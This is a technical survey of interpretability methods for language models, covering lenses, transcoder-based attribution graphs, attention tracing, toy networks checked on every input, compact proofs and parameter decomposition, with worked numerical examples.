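By Stein's identity, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares slope when activations are Gaussian. Yan and colleagues use this to explain the lens as a near-optimal linear prediction of the model's future final-layer activations. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, since a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

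The tuned lens, an older method, offers a partial test. It also uses one linear map per layer, plus a constant, but trains the map to match the model's next-word predictions. If the average Jacobian were close to a regression slope, we might expect the two lenses to give similar readouts.

The J-lens and the tuned lens can rank different words first. On a question that required Sonnet 4.5 to identify a planet and then its color, the J-lens ranked "color" first in the earlier layers, then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first by 38% of the way through the network and kept it first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also compares both with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer's activation. On six kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens found the concepts most reliably and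 the tuned lens least reliably. Removing J-lens vectors from the activations also changed the model's output about twice as much on questions with an unstated step. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word.

One explanation is that a regression captures whatever tends to follow an activation, including the results of later computation. If the model usually outputs "red" after representing Mars in such questions, a regression can learn to map the Mars representation directly to "red". A Jacobian measures the response to a very small change to the activation, which may be too small to trigger the later steps. The Jacobian is therefore more likely to return the concept already represented.

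This can't be the whole explanation, because later computation alone does not make the two slopes differ. Stein's identity holds however much computation lies between the activation and the output, as long as the activations are Gaussian and the output depends only on the activation in question. If the slopes differ, at least one of these conditions must fail.

Clusters of activations would break the Gaussian condition. Suppose an activation h is always close to −1 or 1, equally often, and later layers compute tanh(10h). The output is then almost exactly −1 or 1, so the least-squares slope is about 1. But the curve is nearly flat at both clusters, so the average Jacobian is practically zero. Gaussian activations would include values near h = 0, where the curve is steep, and these would raise the average Jacobian to match the least-squares slope. Activation plateaus suggest that real activations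 may often lie in flat regions like these.

The other condition fails too, because later layers also read other positions, so an activation can predict an output that it does not affect.

Even so, the tuned lens is an imperfect test of the theory. It minimizes errors in probabilities rather than squared errors in activations, and it predicts only the next word, while the J-lens covers all later positions. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix barely changed the activation, and its advantage in predicting the next word came from the constant term alone. A better comparison would fit a least-squares map to the same future activations that the J-lens uses.

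Yan and colleagues measured the theory's errors in Qwen3-8B. The errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian activations were both large in early layers and shrank toward the output. The theory is therefore most accurate near the end of the model, where all three lenses give nearly the same readout anyway. In the middle layers, the J-lens seems to be useful partly because it predicts the output less well than a regression would.

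### Noisy early layers and small models

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens returned mostly meaningless words. The Anthropic researchers could not tell whether these layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or the lens fails to find them. Yan and colleagues favor the second explanation because the approximation errors are largest in these layers.

A modified version called the R-lens supports them. The procedure is almost the same, but it freezes terms as RelP does when calculating the Jacobian, and it halves the gradient where a feed-forward block multiplies two quantities. These changes are meant to stop errors from building up over many layers.

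In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens gave "against" as the top-ranked word in layer 4, and the J-lens never showed it. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. On 30 questions with an unstated step, removing R-lens vectors lowered accuracy more than removing J-lens vectors in nearly all the models.

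At least some of the early noise therefore comes from how the J-lens averages and chains slopes. This does not show that early layers reason with these concepts the way middle layers do, because a model could retrieve "Japan" as soon as it reads "sushi", whatever the question.

The J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on small models. In GPT-2 Small, it ranked the model's next word lower in all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 Medium, it ranked the word higher in only one of 23 layers, at 220 versus 221. It was also worse at predicting each of the next five words of the text, although its average includes later positions. Using 150 passages instead of 30 did not change the outcome on GPT-2 Small.

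Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the typical rank that the J-lens gave the next word in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far worse than the logit lens. Positions at the start of a text often have unusually large activations, so a few of them may have distorted the average. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first several tokens made no meaningful difference.

The GPT-2 results are weaker evidence against the J-lens than they seem. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens was also the worst method at predicting the next word, but it was the best at finding intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 test did not look for. A separate replication on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of the original findings, though it used only 25 passages. We still don't know how large a model has to be for the lens to work, or whether GPT-2 has intermediate concepts for it to find.

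## Circuit graphs traced on single prompts

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, but it keeps details that would be lost in an average over many contexts, which retains only the effects they share. Like a case report in medicine, it can establish that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

### Replacing the MLPs with features

MLPs are hard to trace because a feature usually corresponds to a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace each MLP with a transcoder. This is a wider network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce the MLP's output while keeping few of its units active. Each unit is a feature with two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature responds to the residual stream x, and the decoder vector is what the feature writes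 back:

activation = ReLU(encoder · x + bias)

output = constant + sum of (activation × decoder) over all features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder replaces the computation between two points. Their features seem about equally easy to interpret. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

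Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024. When a transcoder with 10 million features replaced the small model's MLPs, the top next-word prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it.

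Since 50% is too low for explaining individual answers, they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add a fixed error term equal to the difference between each MLP's true output on that prompt and the features' output, which restores the exact output. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors, so the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold, below which the feature outputs nothing.

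The error terms would restore the output even if the features were random, so the exact match is not evidence that the features are right.

### A graph with three nodes

Suppose a graph has a "Dallas" feature, a "Texas" feature and the logit of "Austin". Each edge's strength is the activation of its source node multiplied by a weight.

| Edge | Source activation | Weight | Edge value |
|---|---|---|---|
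| Dallas → Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Texas → Austin | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Dallas → Austin | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

"Texas" has an activation of 2, the sum of its incoming edges. The logit of "Austin" is 3 + 1 = 4, and three quarters of it comes through "Texas".

If we halve the activation of "Dallas" to 2, the graph predicts that "Texas" falls to 1 and "Austin" to 2. But suppose "Texas" has a threshold of 1.5. Then an input of 1 leaves "Texas" at 0, and "Austin" falls to 0.5. The edges add up exactly on the original prompt, but they give the right result for a changed activation only while the same features stay active, much as a gradient in a ReLU network holds only until a neuron switches on or off.

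### What the weights determine and what the prompt determines

If two features are at the same token, the direct weight between them is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second feature's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this weight is the same for every input, so only the first feature's activation depends on the prompt. With the original MLP in place, the slope between the features would also depend on the prompt.

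They illustrate why this matters with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one input might show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames also activate the later feature or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. A fixed weight for every pair of features helps answer both questions.

When the features are at different tokens, attention has to carry the effect, and more of the edge depends on the prompt.

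| Part of an edge | Determined by |
|---|---|
| Activation of the source feature | Prompt |
| Decoder and encoder vectors | Weights |
| What a head copies from a token it attends to | Weights |
| How strongly the head attends to that token | Prompt |
| Normalization divisors | Prompt |

In the three-node graph, "Texas" might be active at the word "Dallas" and affect "Austin" at the end of the sentence. The weight of 1.5 from "Texas" to "Austin" could then be a fixed factor of 3 multiplied by an attention weight of 0.5. On a prompt where the attention weight is only 0.1, the weight from "Texas" to "Austin" is 0.3 and the edge falls from 3 to 0.6, although the model's parameters are the same.

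Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that, because the weights are fixed, we can largely expect a feature to be active again when its main source is active on another input, unless something new suppresses it.

One example is a GPT-2 Small feature that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", opening brackets contribute 103% of the feature's activation at the "2" and 314% at the "3". These contributions exceed 100% because other features, mainly one for closing brackets, subtract from the total. Most of the effect passes through one attention head, which attends to brackets whatever the current word is. Because that attention is predictable, this explanation is more likely than most to hold on other texts.

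Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could infer about a feature without seeing any text that activates it. They used the fixed weights and activations on prompts whose text was hidden from them. They traced one feature in GPT-2 Small back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They had correctly predicted inputs they had not read, though this result covers only the feature's strongest activations.

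### Interference weights

A global map drawn from the model's fixed weights, without prompts, would link nearly every pair of features with a nonzero weight, because millions of features share a stream with only thousands of dimensions. If 10 million features had random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical dot product between two of them would be about 0.016. The largest of one feature's 10 million dot products would be about 0.08 by chance.

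Ameisen and colleagues call such connections interference. A weight between two features has no effect if the source is never active when the target could be. Many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, they found that even among pairs with positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion were never active together in about 150 million tokens, though some of these connections may matter on rarer text.

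One remedy is to multiply each weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × E[a_source × a_target] / E[a_target]

The formula reduces a weight of 0.5 to 0 if the source feature is never active alongside the target, and raises a weight of 0.05 to 0.2 if the source feature's activation averages 4 when the target is active. This made the list for the game feature much easier to interpret. But if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the formula discards a connection that matters. The formula also reintroduces averaging, so the result depends on the texts used to measure the activations.

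The other remedy is to study a narrow domain. Only 10,000 prompts are needed to cover every addition of two numbers below 100, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot the activation of each Claude 3.5 Haiku feature on all of them. Most of the fixed weights between features active on at least ten of these prompts made sense. For 36 + 59, one group of features gives an approximate sum near 92, and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to give a sum ending in 5. Together they produce 95.

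The model needs features for particular pairs of digits as an intermediate step, because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature's input is a sum f(a) + g(b), with one part from each number. Suppose a feature with a threshold of zero is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) are both positive, and so is their total. That total also equals f(1) + g(3) plus f(2) + g(4), so at least one of these must be positive. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. This argument holds for every prompt because it depends only on the form of the features.

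The interventions cover much less. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

### How well graphs predict interventions

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the original model responds to changes in the same way. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the feature's influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, ignoring the sign of the effects.

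Part of this agreement may come from the experiment's design, because the researchers froze attention during the interventions and held the MLP outputs fixed for a few layers. They acknowledge that this makes direct effects between two features nearly certain to match the graph. A more demanding test is whether an effect passes from one feature to a second and then to a third.

They also made the same changes to both models and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two models' responses was about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 40%. The responses diverged considerably more over further layers, and more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization divisors cause much of the error in size. So chaining is fairly accurate over a few layers but unreliable over many, even on the prompt that produced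 the graph.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error terms. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error terms. On one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Shorter paths raise the replacement score, because if features supply 80% of the input at each step, they account for 64% after two steps and 41% after four.

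Shorter paths can also hide a mechanism. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, with "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other. Cross-layer transcoders merged this chain into features in layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the model computes its answer through the chain.

The method fails completely on other prompts. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so no one could trace why the model refused. A graph also leaves out inactive features, even though a model sometimes gives an answer because one feature has suppressed another.

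*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong et al., 2026) extends attribution graphs to Gemma 3 4B, which reads both images and text. Human experts group the features, and the researchers check the resulting circuits by changing feature activations. They run these checks on a version of the model with transcoders in place of the MLPs, so the results are weaker evidence about the original model.

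### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

The best-known case is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorized the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify the state as Texas.

The researchers grouped related features by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote saying a capital. The "Texas" and capital features both lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass this two-step route.

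They then changed the original model's activations. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led to answers that were not capitals. In the strongest test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

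The swap is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce "Sacramento". It does not show how much the original answer depended on that representation. To change an answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values or to values well above normal. They suspect such large changes were needed because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

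The detailed evidence concerns one sentence and a few substitutions. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and say that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is the method's success rate, so we can't use it to estimate how often the model reasons in two steps. They also cite earlier work that did not always find explicit two-step recall in other models. The J-lens swaps cover a broader sample of 50 questions with an unstated step, but on later Claude models.

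### The same question for fifty states

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) repeat the experiment on a larger scale in Gemma-2-2B. Their method runs each feature on a few related sentences and groups features by how they respond. This replaces grouping by hand, which can take about two hours per prompt.

Checking a feature on the extra sentences can correct a label that looks right on one prompt. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active at "is". On the related sentences, it was also active at "as" and "the", most strongly at a "the" just before "capital". The method therefore labeled it as a feature that promotes the word "capital".

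For the Dallas prompt, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A published human annotation sorted 21 features into five groups, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state's prompt, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model gave the second state's capital. With Texas as the target, this worked for 40 of the other 49 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. They also ran swaps between all pairs of states and on three other kinds of question.

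| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labeled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For the state capitals, amplifying the most influential features regardless of their labels worked only 4.2% of the time. The labels therefore add information beyond influence, and they are useful on many prompts of the same form.

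But these figures are weak evidence that the model answers in two steps. For each pair, the researchers tried every combination of the city, state and capital features, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. Amplifying features that promote "Austin" can make the model say "Austin" even if it never represents Texas. Counting only swaps of the state features would be a better test. The drop from 78% for authors to 19% for painters also shows that generalizing from one kind of factual question to another is risky.

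### Planning in models of different sizes

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before the second line began, and changing them changed how the line ended. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) makes this observation testable by setting two conditions for planning. A model plans a word if an internal representation causes it both to produce that word later and to write a context that fits the word. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may prevent it from saying "Austin" two words later. This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital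 was.

The researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". They computed a graph for every example, rather than for a few striking cases, and used a fixed rule to find planning features. A feature counted if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded to texts containing it.

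Only the 14-billion-parameter model gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest models always answered "a". Removing the planning features made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong, while boosting random features did not help. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had planning features but often failed the task.

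Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". The model may therefore use the planned word mainly to override its tendency to write "a". If so, a graph traced on an "an" sentence would poorly describe how the model handles an "a" sentence, even within the same task.

The "accountant" features raise the logit of "an" partly through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an", as the graphs had indicated, and not only directly. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, which left only the direct effect, the logit changed much less.

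Rhyming gave a different result. The larger Qwen-3 models completed couplets with a correct rhyme more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom planned far ahead. The planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku is real, but it does not generalize to all language models that can rhyme.

### Comparing graphs from different prompts

Two graphs can contain the same mechanism without sharing the same features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them, because each feature that promotes the word covers only some of its uses. The features also became more specialized as the transcoder grew. Counting shared features would therefore underestimate how similar two graphs are. Grouping features by hand could overestimate the similarity, because a person decides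 which features count as the same.

When a feature recurs across prompts, that is good evidence that a mechanism generalizes. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references. The model was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the answer from 1995 to 1998.

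Ge and colleagues compared two versions of the name task in GPT-2 Small that differ only in whether "Mary" or "John" comes first. The answer is "Mary" in both, and earlier studies had treated the versions alike. The graphs largely agreed with the known circuit of attention heads but differed subtly between the two versions. Circuits built from heads and their connections also change with the prompts used to find them, so researchers need to compare prompts whether they build circuits from features or from heads.

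### Explaining where the model attends

Freezing attention means a graph shows what a head copied but not why the head attended to that word. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only the obvious fact that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't explain how the model chose that option.

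Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting up the scores that the softmax turns into attention weights. Each score depends on the current word and an earlier word together, so it is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum of (a_i × b_j × w_ij), plus bias and error terms

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the current word, b_j is the activation of feature j at the earlier word, and w_ij is a fixed weight. If a_i is 2, b_j is 3 and w_ij is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. With 100 active features at each word, there are 10,000 such pairs.

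In the "Sally" example, the important heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers reversed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" for these heads alone, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. This required changing 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the other heads' attention, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate, as in self-repair.

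For the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to options marked by "correct answer" features. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer.

This method explains attention scores better than attention weights, because a word's weight also depends on the scores of the other words. A score of 3 gives a word a weight of 0.95 if the only other word scores 0, but 0.27 if the other word scores 4. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores of the competing words, but they have no automatic way to find which ones matter.

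The method also loses some of the linearity that transcoders provide. Many chains of heads can connect two distant features, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so each edge spans only one layer. The edges through MLPs are then gradients again and may be specific to the prompt.

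Other researchers look for the parts of the residual stream that attention responds to. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional features that cause attention heads to attend to the tokens carrying them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores among features, and measures how much of each score the features leave unexplained.

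Kamath and colleagues name each head after its role on the prompt they studied, but they don't expect it to play only that role on other prompts. Researchers had to examine the "negative heads" in GPT-2 Small on ordinary text to discover that they suppress copying. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built *HeadVis* to make such checks easier by showing how a head behaves across many texts.

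## Networks small enough to check on every input

Some small networks have so few possible inputs that researchers can test a global claim on every one. They can't do this for a language model, because it could receive too many prompts to trace a graph for each.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. There are only 12,769 possible pairs. Training used 30% of them, and the network eventually got nearly all the others right.

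This kind of addition works like a clock, on which three hours after 10 is 1. A circle suits the task because counting up 113 steps returns the remainder to where it started. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle of one step. To add two numbers, it has to add their angles, which takes products:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

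On a 12-hour clock, each step is 30°. If 12 is at 0°, 10 is the point (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is the point (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is 1 o'clock.

The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from five circles with different step sizes. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

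A local linear account of this network can be exact and still miss the algorithm. In the first identity, the slope with respect to cos(wa) is cos(wb), so it depends on b. On the clock, this slope is 0 when b is 3, 1 when b is 12 and −1 when b is 6. For a fixed b, the slope holds for changes of any size. But its average over all values of b is zero, which wrongly suggests that cos(wa) has no effect. The global account works because it includes the rule that produces the slopes, a rule that Golden's exact matrices lacked.

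### How the researchers checked it

Nanda and colleagues looked for the predicted sines and cosines throughout the network. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consists of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle, plus a remainder less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along those directions, the sines and cosines of w(a + b) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' output. The complete formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

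The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one circle. This raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five circles from the logits greatly increased the loss, while keeping only the five circles lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output made the network perform worse than random guessing.

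The formula's lower loss shows that the five circles are enough to do the task, but also that the formula and the network are not identical. The network's leftover parts slightly hurt its performance. The difference hardly matters for predicting the network's answers, since the network's loss was already only 0.00000024.

### The same task, a different algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. A standard transformer used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. A version with constant attention weights also placed the numbers on circles, but used the circles differently.

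The second network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°, which is half the angle of the right answer, 1. Other pairs that add up to 1, such as 6 and 7, have midpoints on the same line through the center. Each answer has its own line, so finding the line gives the answer. This method is called the Pizza algorithm because the regions around the lines look like slices.

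Unlike the Clock, the Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7, for example, is the center, which lies on every line, so it doesn't identify the answer. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. It got 32.8% of the answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

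Finding circles in a network therefore doesn't identify its algorithm, and neither does a fairly good fit. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in its logits, but the Pizza formula explained 99%.

Gradients helped to distinguish the Pizza algorithm from the Clock algorithm. The Pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint between the two numbers' points, so a small change to either point has the same effect on the output, while in the Clock algorithm the effects generally differ. The average cosine similarity between the gradients for the two points was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the standard one. Gradients can thus rule out a proposed global algorithm even when averaging them would not reveal the right one.

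### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all inputs. The paper studies 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward blocks. Each network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

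The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 10, 8, 8, 8, the 10 gets about 12 times as much attention as each 8, or 80% of the total.

A proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs is one such proof, but it is very long. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

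The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. If the network is right on all the relevant inputs of this kind, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. A shorter proof also uses the fact that the head gives little weight to numbers well below the largest. This proof treats all of those numbers as if they were the worst one.

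| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ only in how they handle quantities that depend on the same number. Suppose one quantity is 5 when y is 0 and 1 when y is 1, while another is 1 when y is 0 and 5 when y is 1. Their sum is always 6. A proof that takes the minimum of each separately gets 1 + 1 = 2, because the two minimums occur at different values of y. Combining the parts that depend on y before taking the minimum avoids this and doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

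The networks in the last two rows are just as accurate as those in the first, so a guarantee of 70% means only that the proof cannot rule out failures on the other 30% of inputs. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. The link was moderate. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the quality of one approximation explained 41% of the variation in the bound.

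The main obstacle is small errors with no known structure. Suppose a calculation ignores 100 terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, the total error is typically about 0.1, and a right answer that leads by 0.5 almost always stays ahead. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for an error of 1, so it can't guarantee the answer.

Something similar happened when the researchers approximated each of the matrices that determine attention. Each approximation ignored only a small remainder, but the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the resulting guarantee was useless. Chaining can therefore give a good approximation without giving a useful proof. The certificates of Hadad and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty because they cover only inputs near chosen images, whereas these proofs cover every input.

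### Circuits planted in advance

Researchers can also build a network around a known circuit and test whether their methods find it. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every step of the computation is known. However, these networks are unlike trained ones because their weights are not learned.

*InterpBench* (2024) is meant to make the test more realistic. It contains 85 transformers trained so that their heads and feed-forward blocks play the same roles as the parts of a Tracr network. It also contains a transformer with 6 layers of 4 heads each that implements a simplified version of the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed for the name task.

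With a planted circuit, one can identify the components that a gradient-based method misses and those it wrongly includes. Faithfulness scores like those in MIB do not show these errors. But a planted circuit has a clear boundary by design, so a method could do well on it and still do poorly on a trained model in which backup components and partly shared mechanisms blur that boundary.

### Splitting the weights

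Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts, each of which should do the same job wherever the network uses it. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) require the parts to add up to the original weights. They also want each part to be simple and the network to use as few parts as possible on each input.

One method uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the network matters for a given input. It keeps the parts with the largest estimates and trains them so that together they reproduce the network's output. The method thus uses local linear estimates to find a set of parts for all inputs.

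One test used a network that squeezes five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. When only one feature is active, the network uses only that feature's column of its weight matrix, so the correct decomposition has five parts, one for each column. The parts that Braun and colleagues found pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short.

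In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) dropped the gradient estimates because they are often poor measures of what a part does. Their method learns to predict an importance between 0 and 1 for each part on each input. It then multiplies each part by a random number between that importance and 1, and trains the whole system to keep the output the same. A part with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. In the same test, the lengths of the parts were within 1% of the right values.

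The new method also contradicted an earlier result. Braun and colleagues had studied a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, and had split its output matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the whole matrix acts as a single part, and they attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of how many parts to keep. The researchers had not been sure beforehand which answer was right, even for a network this small.

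*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the stochastic method to transformers. It recovered the expected two-step copying circuit in a toy model. In GPT-2 Small, removing one or two parts made the model less likely to predict "golf" as Tiger Woods's sport and left unrelated facts largely unaffected. The evaluation was qualitative and covered only a few tasks.

### A condition for merging explanations

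*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for combining explanations of single inputs. If one input needs the parts in set S₁ and another needs those in S₂, a network with every part in either set, and no others, should still give the right output on both inputs.

Even if the unneeded parts can all be removed together on each input, the merged network can still be wrong. Suppose that on one input, part A adds 5 to a logit and part B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. If a second input needs only A, the merged network contains A but not B, and the logit on the first input is 5 too high.

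The VPD method therefore requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded parts is removed, completely or partly. This requirement also excludes a decomposition that simply memorizes a separate set of weights for each training input, which would explain every training input perfectly without showing anything about how the network works. Since nobody can test every combination, VPD searches for the most damaging ones during training.

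VPD found about 10,000 active parts in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. An average of 205 are needed at each token. Using only the parts needed at each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

The merging condition holds only weakly. The table shows how much the model's predictions changed when the search was allowed more steps to find a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded parts. A divergence of 0 means they did not change.

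| Search steps | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

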